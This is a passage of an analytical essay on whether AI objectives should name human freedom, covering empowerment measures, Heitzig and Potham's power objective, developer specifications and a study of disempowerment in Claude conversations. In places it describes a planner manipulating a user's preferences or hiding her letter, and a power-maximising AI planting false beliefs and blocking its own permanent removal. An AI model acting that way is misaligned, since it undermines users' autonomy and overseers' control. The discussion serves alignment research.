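The most informative conflicts between welfare and freedom are missing from records of how people behave. Nobody has lived under a planner as good as Vera's, and the argument from third alternatives suggests that welfare and freedom may go together only until a system finds better ways to produce welfare. Developers can describe such a planner and ask people what they think, as Weijers and Rowland did with Boris and the machine, but someone has to think of the question first.

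Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choosing which of infinitely many possible comparisons to put to people requires some theory of what they value. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to know that it shows up in conflicts between, say, honesty and kindness. Likewise, a developer has to suspect that freedom matters before asking raters about Vera. Even if the written objective doesn't mention freedom, the developer has still named it in the design of the questions.

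The derivation also makes the system's task easier by assuming that it can already measure welfare and freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. The obvious explanation is that she prefers apples, but she might value only buying those exact fruits in that order. The same paper also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a bias towards simple explanations can't rule out that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This rules out the strange explanations, but it doesn't show which of the table's three rows is right, since all three could describe sensible people.

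### Changing what people want

So far, Vera's preferences have stayed the same while the system learned about them. But an assistant that deals with someone every day can change that person's preferences.

Suppose Vera rates each year of her life by averaging its welfare and its freedom, with two-thirds of the weight on welfare. This is the same trade-off as a weight of 0.5. She gives a year of advice 8.33 and a year of management 6.33. The planner maximizes the total of her ratings, each based on her preferences at the time. Suppose one year of management would make her stop caring about freedom. The planner loses 2 points in that year, but afterwards she rates each year of management at 9, which is 0.67 more than the 8.33 she would have given advice. Three more years of management make up the loss, and after that the planner is ahead.

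With these numbers, the planner would do even better, earning 10 points a year, if it could persuade Vera to care only about freedom and then leave her alone. The objective rewards the planner for moving her preferences towards whatever it can supply most of. Here that is freedom, but it will be management if the planner gets better at managing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar incentive for general-purpose assistants. If an assistant's reward depends on its instructions and it adds up rewards across all of them, it can gain by steering the user towards instructions that are easier to satisfy.

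The planner could go by the preferences Vera had at the start. A managed year would then always score 6.33, so the planner would advise her. But people also change in ways they are glad of. A system that held Ruth to her preferences as a young lawyer might never have let her become a carpenter. The planner could instead go by what people would want if they were better informed, which helps when they change their minds because they learned something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this doesn't help when people change through drift, a deliberate decision or a transforming experience, because their new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones. Someone has to say which changes are legitimate, and it isn't obvious how.

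A natural answer is that a change is legitimate if Vera made it herself, knowing what was going on and without anyone manipulating her. A developer who uses this test of autonomy has put freedom into the specification, as a condition on which preferences count, and cannot claim to have derived freedom's importance from preferences alone. A hedonist could use a different test, such as whether the change made Vera happier, but the planner's year of management might well pass it.

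### Preferences without reasons

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. A preference only ranks options, without showing why someone ranks them that way. Edelman and colleagues note that putting a career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

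Suppose two people refuse to let a planner run their lives. One thinks planners make too many mistakes, and the other wants to run her own life. They make the same choice until someone builds a planner that makes no mistakes, which the first accepts and the second still refuses. A system that has learned only from their earlier refusals can't predict this difference, although a short conversation with each person would have revealed it.

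Some people may have no ranking of welfare and freedom for a system to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. Suppose emigrating would give her 4 more points of welfare and 8 fewer of freedom, and that people in her position emigrate half the time. The Boltzmann model implies that 4 − 8w = 0, so the system infers that w, the weight on freedom, is 0.5. But perhaps these people are torn because they can't compare the two goods. A sign of this would be that slightly better pay abroad made no difference to them. The system would then have a precise weight for a trade-off that the people themselves haven't settled, and might steer them towards whichever country it rated higher.

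The comparisons used to train assistants are even narrower. Raters often judge qualities such as how well a response follows its instructions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these ratings don't show what is good for the user overall. For example, a rater who prefers the response that sorts out Vera's diary hasn't endorsed having an AI plan her whole life.

Their alternative is to align an AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people affected should negotiate. Preferences then serve as evidence about those standards. They suggest that when someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant respects their autonomy, helps them make an informed decision and doesn't try to optimise their life. This approach avoids a general theory of the good but still names freedom as part of the assistant's job.

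Edelman and colleagues want "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without saying which values people should hold. ("Thick" here describes how a system represents values, not thick welfare.) In one method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should talk to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in deciding, and leaves out slogans and merely instrumental aims such as getting rich. This should pick up freedom from people who care about it for its own sake. If they treat it only as a means, the method should discard it, so its designers have already decided that only final value counts. The method may also miss people like Tomas, who doesn't notice what he lacks. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

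### What people value and what is good

A system that learned exactly what people value might still not learn what is good. Many people once valued racial segregation, and a system trained on their preferences would have learned that value too. Yudkowsky gives the example of black people having to ride in the back of the bus, and wants an AI to work out which of today's ordinary practices will look as bad to later generations. This is a reason to idealise preferences before acting on them, but the idealisation then needs its own justification.

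People can also be drawn to things other than what they call good, and a system's data determines which of the two it learns. A man may write warmly about independence and let an app choose his music, his route to work and his dinner. A model trained on his writing will learn that freedom matters a good deal, while one trained on his behaviour may learn that it hardly matters. If everyone in Tomas's village is used to being unable to leave, either kind of data may lead a system to infer that a road isn't worth building.

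Learning that people value freedom may not protect it, because most people care more about their own freedom than about their neighbours'. Suppose nine villagers would each gain 1 point if a tenth, whose religion they find odd, stopped holding prayer meetings, and he would lose 8 points. A system that adds up preferences will stop the meetings, because 9 is more than 8, even though it has correctly learned how much all ten care about their own freedom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people whose claims are at stake should sometimes have a veto, and give the example of copyright holders whose stories a model could reproduce. A veto for the tenth villager would protect his meetings, but someone would have to write it into the specification.

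### Does the case against fixed lists count against naming freedom?

A developer who doubts that a system can learn freedom by itself may still be reluctant to write it down. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed account of human values is enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned, whether it takes the form of a formula, a set of principles or a learned model of preferences. The argument combines three problems:

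- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose.
- Liberty, equality, mercy and other values have no common scale, as Isaiah Berlin held.
- An AI system changes the world it operates in, so the terms in its specification come to mean something different.

Spizzirri adds that the usual remedy for one problem runs into another. For example, a developer can respect the variety of values by keeping several objectives separate, but the system must still weigh them against each other to choose an action.

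The gap between facts and values is a bigger problem for learning the value of freedom from behaviour than for naming it in a specification. Both a written clause and an inferred weight are moral commitments, but because the clause is openly one and the weight looks like a measurement, people can more easily examine and dispute the clause.

Berlin's view that there is no correct rate of exchange between freedom and welfare is a good reason to distrust any exact weight on freedom, whether 0.5 or zero. Leaving freedom out gives it a weight of zero, so welfare takes priority whenever the two conflict.

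The problem of changing meanings is more serious, and one of Spizzirri's examples concerns freedom. Developers train an assistant to respect users' autonomy by getting their consent before it does anything important. The assistant becomes part of their lives, and they approve things they would once have refused, because it has learned to win their trust and trusting users are easier to help. It still gets explicit approval, but the approval may no longer show that they are deciding for themselves. So a clause that defines respect for freedom as getting approval will eventually fail. A vaguer clause can leave the assistant unsure what to do. Edelman and colleagues point out that an assistant told only to be helpful could respond to a student's take-home exam by giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas, and "respect autonomy" wouldn't settle the matter either. These are good reasons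 to word the clause carefully and check how a system applies it, but not to omit it, since without it the assistant might not even ask for approval.

Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor. The trap arises when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, which suggests that developers should name freedom and keep revising the clause.

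Leaving freedom out may be a harder mistake to correct than naming it, even though Yudkowsky worried that a rule is harder to remove than to add. If developers name freedom and it turns out to have no value of its own, people will still be free to say so and have the clause removed, provided the developers haven't made it permanent. If developers leave it out and it turns out to matter, the people who need to complain may be as content as Vera and Tomas, and so may not complain.

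## AI objectives that name freedom or power directly

A developer who names freedom in an AI's objective still has to specify what the AI should measure. Researchers have proposed several objectives based on people's freedom or power, and in some of them the AI has no other goal. The proposals differ on what Ruth, Vera and Tomas have lost.

### Control measured in bits

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined an agent's *empowerment* as the channel capacity between its actions and the later state of the world. Channel capacity comes from communication theory, where it measures how much information a sender can get through a noisy line. Here the actions are the signals, and the state of the world is what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the largest value that

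H(S) − H(S | A)

can take, whatever mix of actions the agent uses. H(S) is the uncertainty about the resulting state before anyone knows what the agent will do, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once they know. If Vera has four buttons that reliably produce four different outcomes, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons do the same thing, it is zero.

Klyubin and his co-authors wanted to explain the behaviour of living things. In a passage that Jacob Cannell quotes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, they point out that a bacterium in sugary water, a chimpanzee with high status and a person with money all have more options. This measure of options, called empowerment, appeals to AI researchers because an assistant can increase it for a person without knowing what she wants.

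Many later systems use *effective* empowerment, which is the same quantity calculated from what the person actually does. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. Losing the option to go back to the law lowers Ruth's channel capacity, but because she would never take that option, her effective empowerment stays the same if the AI predicts her behaviour correctly.

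### A minimum, and a set of best lives

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, start from the capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum. Their model gives each person three sets of possible lives:

- Q, her freedom, contains every way of living open to her, given her resources, her abilities and the society around her.
- Q* contains the lives in Q that keep her above a minimum level of each basic capability, such as health, affiliation and control over her environment.
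- M contains the lives in Q that are best by her own considered values. A life is in M unless some other available life does at least as well on all her aims and better on one.

M can have many members because the model scores a life separately on each aim and never adds up the scores. If one life has a better career and another has a better family life, the model ranks neither above the other. It therefore doesn't need a weight on freedom like the w in earlier examples.

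London and Heidari set two necessary conditions for an AI system's treatment of a person. The system must not leave Q* empty, and for every life in M, it must leave her something at least as good by her own values. Ruth's brother meets both conditions when he deletes her name, since she can still be a carpenter and a life in the law isn't among her best lives. Because the conditions are only necessary, meeting them doesn't make the deletion permissible, but neither one explains what is wrong with it.

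The model handles Tomas's case better. The minimum doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good life, so if the village leaves him too little control over his environment, a road would be a meaningful benefit even though he doesn't miss one. An extra option that improves neither Q* nor M is only a weak benefit. London and Heidari give the example of a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone, and Vera's new timber suppliers are probably a weak benefit too.

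London and Heidari's account of paternalism also explains what is wrong with hiding Vera's letter. Suppose a friend, deep in conversation, steps onto a downtown train when you know she wants to go uptown, and you pull her off. They think this is justified because you know what she would choose if well informed, she is missing a fact, you have no time to tell her, and a tug on the hand is proportionate. Hiding the letter isn't justified in this way, because Vera's planner has plenty of time to tell her about the city.

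London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and developers. They don't intend anyone to turn it into code and automate compliance with it.

### Power as the chance of attaining goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham do offer something to compute. In their *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, whose layers appeared at the start, C is the probability that a person attains a particular goal if she tries to, discounted for delay. To calculate it, the AI needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, including the mistakes they make. A person's individual power is

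I = log₂(C₁^z + C₂^z + … + Cₙ^z)

with one term for each goal she might have. The exponent z is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2.

Suppose that Vera might want to be a carpenter, a boatbuilder, a gardener or a cook. With z = 2 and no discounting, four ways of treating her compare as follows:

| What the AI does | Her chance of each trade if she aims for it | Sum of squares | Power |
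|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her to try her luck | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Secures carpentry, which it judges best for her | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Secures whichever trade she chooses | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Assigns her a trade by lottery | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 bits |

If carpentry is best for Vera and she would choose it anyway, the second and third rows lead to the same life. A welfare-only objective with a thin account of welfare then ranks them equally, and favors the second if it is slightly cheaper. On Heitzig and Potham's measure, the two rows differ by 2 bits. The measure also counts Ruth's loss. If she has four attainable goals and one is returning to the law, the deletion reduces her power from 2 bits to about 1.58, even if she never finds out.

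The formula follows from a set of axioms:

1. Only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to. A better chance of any goal adds power, a hopeless goal adds nothing, and a goal whose chance is the same in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives more power. It follows that power depends on a sum with one term, f(C), for each goal.
2. Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. So f curves upwards.
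3. Delaying every goal equally multiplies all the chances by the same factor, and this must not change which of two situations gives more power. The only functions that satisfy this and also give zero for a hopeless goal are multiples of C^z. By step 2, z is greater than 1.
4. When two parts of life don't affect each other, their powers add. Four trades and two towns make eight combinations, and 2 bits plus 1 bit should be 3 bits. The logarithm achieves this because it turns products into sums.

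Step 2 is the one that should worry a defender of freedom, because an AI can take away one of a person's uncertain options and still increase her power by this measure. If Vera has an even chance of attaining each of two goals, her power is −1 bit. If the AI makes one goal certain and the other impossible, her power rises to 0.

How far this goes depends on z, which the axioms don't fix. At z = 1.5, leaving Vera to try her luck at four trades is worth 0.5 bits, more than securing carpentry for her. At z = 3, it is worth −1 bit, less than securing carpentry. Heitzig and Potham choose z = 2 partly for symmetry. With four goals, full control then gives 2 bits, an outcome fixed in advance gives 0, and a lottery gives −2. This convention is tidy, but symmetry is too weak a reason for choosing a value that can determine whether an AI leaves people to take their chances or manages their lives.

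Step 1 treats all goals alike, a problem it shares with counting options. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that some added capabilities don't help people flourish, such as being able to become a hitman. Heitzig and Potham can partly answer this, since a hitman reduces other people's power, but they have less to say about trivial goals. If buying from each of eight timber suppliers is a separate goal, the suppliers alone give Vera 3 bits, more than she gets from choosing among four trades. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variants than others, and suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But then Vera's power depends on how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

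### Whose power counts most

To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂(2^(−xI₁) + 2^(−xI₂) + …)

where x is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the objective protects the people with least power. Suppose x is 1, and Ruth and her brother each have 1 bit, the power to choose between two things. The sum in brackets is ½ + ½ = 1. If he takes away her last choice, her term alone rises to 1, so the sum is above 1 however much power he gains. No gain to him can make up for her loss.

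Gains to two people can outweigh one person's loss of their last bit. If three people start with 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 3, the sum falls to 1.25, which counts as an improvement. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to k others requires x to be at least log₂(k + 1). For the villager whose nine neighbours wanted his prayer meetings stopped, x must be at least about 3.3, assuming that everyone starts with 1 bit and the meetings are his last choice.

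The objective gives less protection to people with more choices. If Ruth and her brother each have four attainable goals and she loses one, her term rises from 1/4 to 1/3. When x is 1, this is offset if her brother goes from four goals to six. If he gains more than two, the objective counts the overall change as an improvement. Like Raz's view, the objective protects a minimum for everyone but not each particular freedom.

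Heitzig and Potham use similar formulas to combine power over time and across uncertain futures, penalising risky plans and periods of low power. The AI usually takes actions that score well, but not always the one that scores best. This is because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation might drive to bad extremes.

### What such an AI would do

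An AI that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's AI would offer fewer, because people make mistakes. Suppose Vera is nine times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. She picks correctly three-quarters of the time from a menu of four, but only about a third from a menu of twenty. With z at 2, her power is greatest with a menu of eight.

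The AI would also ask for confirmation. Suppose that Vera gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and that each step of delay discounts the value of success by 1 percent. If the AI obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm once and starts again whenever her answers differ, the chance rises to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces the chance by more than preventing mistakes raises it. The AI can't delay obeying forever, because then she couldn't attain the goal.

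The AI would also make commitments. Heitzig and Potham prove that if a single, perfectly rational person is unsure what the AI will do, the AI never reduces her power by committing in advance to its best policy, and usually increases it. Knowing what the AI will do lets her plan around it. They also expect the AI to follow social norms and share resources fairly evenly, though they don't prove this.

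They concede some less welcome results. The AI might give people false beliefs about one another when this helps them cooperate. It would usually let people pause it but often stop them from removing it permanently, because they would lose its help. It might gain more power than it gives, for example by making discoveries that only it can use. It would withhold the means of self-harm from people likely to use them, because harm reduces their later power. This last policy promotes freedom without respecting it, in Intropi's sense.

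Heitzig and Potham reply that the AI would do these things only when they increase human power as the objective measures it, so they aren't clearly undesirable. That reply is convincing only if the measure includes everything important, and it omits a good deal of autonomy. A person who acts on a false belief planted by an AI may attain more of her goals, but she directs her life less. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing false beliefs, which would amount to naming honesty in the objective as well.

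Heitzig and Potham's objective has one advantage over learned objectives, which can reward a planner for changing what Vera wants. Their formula never refers to her actual goals, so a planner following it would gain nothing directly by changing them.

An earlier version of the proposal, Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), relies more on convenient design choices and less on axioms. In it, the AI assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say this assumption is there to reward the AI for making commitments and isn't meant to be realistic. They also list "not disempower humans (by definition)" among the behaviours to expect. The 2026 list rightly omits this, because an AI whose objective combines many people's power can still reduce one person's.

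### Experiments

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach. The AI didn't know her goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

An assistant that tries to preserve another agent's options can restrict its movement if it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant tried to maximise the number of places another agent could reach. The agent's reward lay at the end of a narrow tunnel, where it would have few places to go. The assistant got out of the way when it had a long planning horizon, but blocked the tunnel to preserve the agent's options when it had a short one.

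Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code. They trained the assistant to continue human-written programs only as far as another model could easily predict the text, so it writes the routine parts and stops where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them 31 percent more often.

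This is encouraging for programmers, but the method assumes that the assistant may as well make any choice it can predict. On that assumption, a planner that could predict everything Vera would do could make all her choices for her. The study also doesn't show that the participants valued control for its own sake, because they may just have liked getting useful suggestions.

Ordinary preference training may not teach assistants to hold back like this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a test in which a preference model chose among Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. The preference model sometimes preferred a potentially disempowering reply even when a better one was available, perhaps because people like such replies in the short term. The paper therefore recommends preference models that score empowerment explicitly.

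A clause that protects the user's power may not protect anyone else's. Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user in 400 randomly generated grid worlds, each of which also contained a bystander. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The researchers checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

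| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost power: user's empowerment as the aim | Bystander lost power: user's inferred goal as the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For the two stronger kinds of assistant, aiming at the user's power was much less harmful than aiming at the user's inferred goal, even though the assistant took no account of the bystander's interests. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had little reason to freeze the bystander because it calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander would move at random.

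They also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective. In 106 layouts where the original objective had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's power in 52 percent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's success fell substantially. Heitzig and Potham's objective includes everyone from the start, so it would face the same trade-off.

### Does the objective need welfare too?

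People often use up their options to get something they want. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues tested an AI copilot that helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to take over and hover, because a craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground. A system that treated Ruth's options as an end in itself could go wrong in the same way.

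Heitzig and Potham's measure partly avoids this. Landing is one of the pilot's possible goals, and she can attain it only if the copilot will eventually let her land. But letting her land when she is ready may still leave her with less power afterwards. Their result about confirmation avoids this difficulty by assuming that the AI has committed in advance to obeying.

Suffering is a more serious omission. A person who can enter any of four trades, but would be miserable in all of them, still has 2 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham could reply that being free of misery is itself a possible goal, so the AI has a reason to make it attainable, but their formula gives that goal no special importance. Making relief from severe pain attainable would add 0.32 bits, the same as making a fifth trade attainable. The reply is also weak for people who can't act on their own behalf, such as infants. A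 commenter on Cannell's post objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that aimed only at their power would pursue different things for them than they want.

Cannell accepts part of this. Cannell argues that more power makes almost any long-term aim easier to achieve, so an AI can serve people's distant goals without knowing them. For the short term, Cannell suggests relying more on values learned from people. On this view, power is a stand-in for welfare that nobody can yet specify. Ellis and colleagues similarly describe empowerment as a proxy for what the person wants, and Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper calls power "essential for wellbeing". None of these statements implies that freedom has final value.

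If power is only a stand-in for welfare, it should matter less as the AI learns what people want. Heitzig and Potham mention a version of their objective in which it does, because an average weighted by how likely each goal is replaces the plain sum over goals. While the AI considers Vera's four trades equally likely, securing whichever one she chooses scores 2 bits higher than securing only carpentry. Once the AI is 97 percent sure that she wants carpentry, the difference is only 0.04 bits. Under the plain sum, the difference stays at 2 bits however well the AI knows her. A developer who thinks freedom has final value therefore has a reason to keep the plain sum even after the AI has learned what people want, while one who regards freedom as a stand-in should switch to the weighted average.

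A developer can also use power as a constraint and give the AI some other aim, such as promoting welfare. In one version that Heitzig and Potham describe, the AI may take an action only if it expects long-term human power to be at least as high as if power stayed at its present level. The AI could then relieve pain even if doing so added no bits of power. But the constraint covers everyone's power combined, so it could allow Ruth's brother to delete her name if other people gained enough. And because its baseline is present power, the constraint would give the AI no reason to build a road to Tomas's village.

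## What published specifications name, and how deployed assistants behave

The companies behind the most widely used AI assistants describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, rather than giving it a formula for human power. They use this description in training, for example to generate practice conversations. These documents show whether the developers thought freedom worth naming, but finding out whether naming it made any difference requires looking at how the assistants behave.

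### Three developers' documents

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) names autonomy more than once. Its account of helpfulness lists respecting people's right to make decisions within their own purview separately from caring about their long-term well-being. Anthropic also wants Claude to support people's agency and freedom, and to respect choices Claude wouldn't make itself. One reason it gives is that people who can get more done are often better able to direct their own lives. This treats self-direction as worth having, but leaves open whether it is good for its own sake or as part of a good life.

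Anthropic's rough guidance is that if someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Vera's job in the city is such a case. Claude could warn her that she will be miserable there, but if she still wants to go, it should normally help her write her acceptance.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The versions OpenAI published in 2025 include users' freedom as a general principle, to be maximised as far as is safe and feasible. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also commits the company to "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. If a user is drifting away from longer-term goals she has told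 the assistant about, the assistant should briefly point this out and then respect her decision. But the Spec also forbids the assistant to encourage or enable self-harm, whatever the user wants. So freedom is an aim with limits, and OpenAI does not specify how much of it an assistant may give up for a given gain in welfare.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing its task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. "Autonomy" here means the model's independence, which Microsoft wants to limit. Human control over AI doesn't guarantee anyone's freedom in her own life. Vera's planner could obey every instruction from its operators, and shut down when asked, while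 still hiding her letters. Anthropic's constitution also generally puts not undermining human oversight of AI ahead of Claude's other values, but it names users' autonomy as well. Microsoft hasn't yet used its draft in training, so no model's behaviour can count as evidence for or against it.

### Making flourishing the aim

*Positive Alignment* proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It is a research proposal written partly by people who work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of these companies has adopted it as a specification. It seems the approach most likely to work without naming freedom separately, because it lists personal autonomy among the things that may make up a good life.

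Yet the proposal gives autonomy a second role. Its definition requires systems to support flourishing in a "user-authored" way, so that individuals and communities decide which goals a system pursues for them. Without this condition, according to the proposal, positive alignment could turn into paternalism. It compares a good system to a doctor or lawyer whose client benefits from expert judgment but keeps the final choice.

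The paper's stated aim is flourishing, but it names autonomy both as something that may be good for people and as a limit on how a system may promote their good. The limit is needed because other goods can outweigh autonomy when it is only a part of welfare, as Vera's case showed. If Vera has to authorise the goals, the system can't decide that a quiet life by the sea is best for her and arrange it.

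The condition is less clear when people change their minds. *Positive Alignment* suggests that models should sometimes resist a user's short-term preferences when these conflict with her stated long-term goals, and that an assistant's memory could give reflective values priority over impulsive requests. Suppose Vera told her assistant at thirty that she wanted to stay on the coast, and at forty she asks for help applying for the city job. The assistant has to decide whether this is an impulse or a new goal. OpenAI's rule seems better here because the assistant only has to remind Vera of what she said and let her decide.

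### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Evidence about what assistants do in practice comes mainly from *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. On its definition, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are not authentically her own, or
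3. her actions don't fit her values.

The researchers illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe the forest is degraded scrubland, or press her into caring less about nature than she really does. Or she might ask it to write her public comment because she is short of time, and the comment might not express her view.

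This definition covers autonomy but not option freedom. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values isn't situationally disempowered. Tomas probably isn't either, since the lack of a road doesn't distort his beliefs or values. Losing a skill counts only if the person needs it to see things accurately or to act on what she values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered in this sense.

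Transcripts rarely show a person's authentic values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but a good doctor doesn't do so. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When checked against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the second model's ratings were within one level.

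Severe potential was rare. The most common severe kind, in which the assistant might distort a person's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe kinds each appeared in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The order changes when moderate cases are included, and the researchers' closer analysis drew on 13,172 conversations in which people handed over actions at a moderate or severe level, compared with 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for beliefs.

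Rates were also higher on subjects where people make decisions about their own lives. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development, which made up about 40 percent of use.

Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and to have taken an action that didn't fit their values in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking an assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

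Most of these users asked for what they got, so their situation is more like the version of the story in which Vera hires the planner herself than the one in which she never asked for one. Some had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and give them instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. They returned each time to ask what to say next. On Wall's view, a person who hands over all her decisions loses autonomy even if she does so freely. The study uses a milder standard, counting deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit. That standard seems right for a single message, but it is less convincing for someone who asks an assistant whether to shower or eat first, as one group of users did.

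Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in which users left ratings.

### Approval is not welfare

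Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment.

The exceptions were conversations in which users had already acted or judged in ways that didn't fit their values, where approval was well below average. The study often identified these cases partly by signs of regret, as when people who had sent a message drafted by the assistant wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have listened to their own intuition. The low ratings therefore partly reflect how the cases were selected. The users who had adopted false beliefs are more revealing, because most expressed no regret and their approval was above average.

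No major theory of welfare treats approval and welfare as the same thing. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a message that later ends a friendship. A hedonist has to count how she feels next month as well as when she clicks. A desire theorist can point out that she wanted a message that would mend things and didn't get one. On an objective list theory, false beliefs or dependence can make a user's life worse even while she enjoys the conversation. A user who thinks an assistant has uncovered a conspiracy against her is like the woman in the locked room at Christmas, in that her endorsement is sincere but depends on a mistake.

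The ratings don't show that the flagged conversations harmed people, either. Someone who asks an assistant to write a difficult email may get a good one and be right to be pleased. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left more of the decision to them. The researchers acknowledge that the result may reflect a robust human wish to defer.

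People can value making their own decisions and still be glad to hand over a particular one, especially a frightening one. Participants in the Zurich experiment gave up money to keep control of a decision, but they were choosing between abstract projects and had no reason to think that the other person knew better. Someone writing to an estranged sister may think that the assistant does know better. The conversations with severe disempowerment potential also included many people in distress.

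### What ordinary preference training rewards

Training on approval would plausibly encourage disempowering replies. The study checked this in the 360-prompt test mentioned earlier. The researchers chose the prompts from 3,600 candidates and sampled 32 replies to each. They then used *best-of-N*, in which a preference model scores N replies to the same prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. The larger N is, the more strongly the preference model's scores affect the result.

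Suppose half of the replies to a prompt are disempowering and N is 4. A preference model whose rankings don't depend on disempowerment will pick a disempowering reply half the time, whatever N is. If the model always ranks disempowering replies below the others, it will pick one only when all four are disempowering, about 6 percent of the time. If it always ranks them above the others, it will pick one about 94 percent of the time.

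The researchers compared a standard preference model, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, with two artificial ones of these extreme kinds. On average, the standard model behaved much like the indifferent one. Selecting replies by its scores didn't much change how often they were disempowering. It therefore didn't push people towards dependence, although the ratings might have suggested it would, and it didn't protect them from it either. Training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness apparently didn't make this model favour replies that leave people in charge of their own lives.

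The prompts aren't typical of ordinary use, and the model that classified the replies was inconsistent. It sometimes classified two replies with identical advice differently because one added something like "but you know best". A preference model trained on such a grader's judgments might learn to reward the phrase.

### Six behaviours and 25 models

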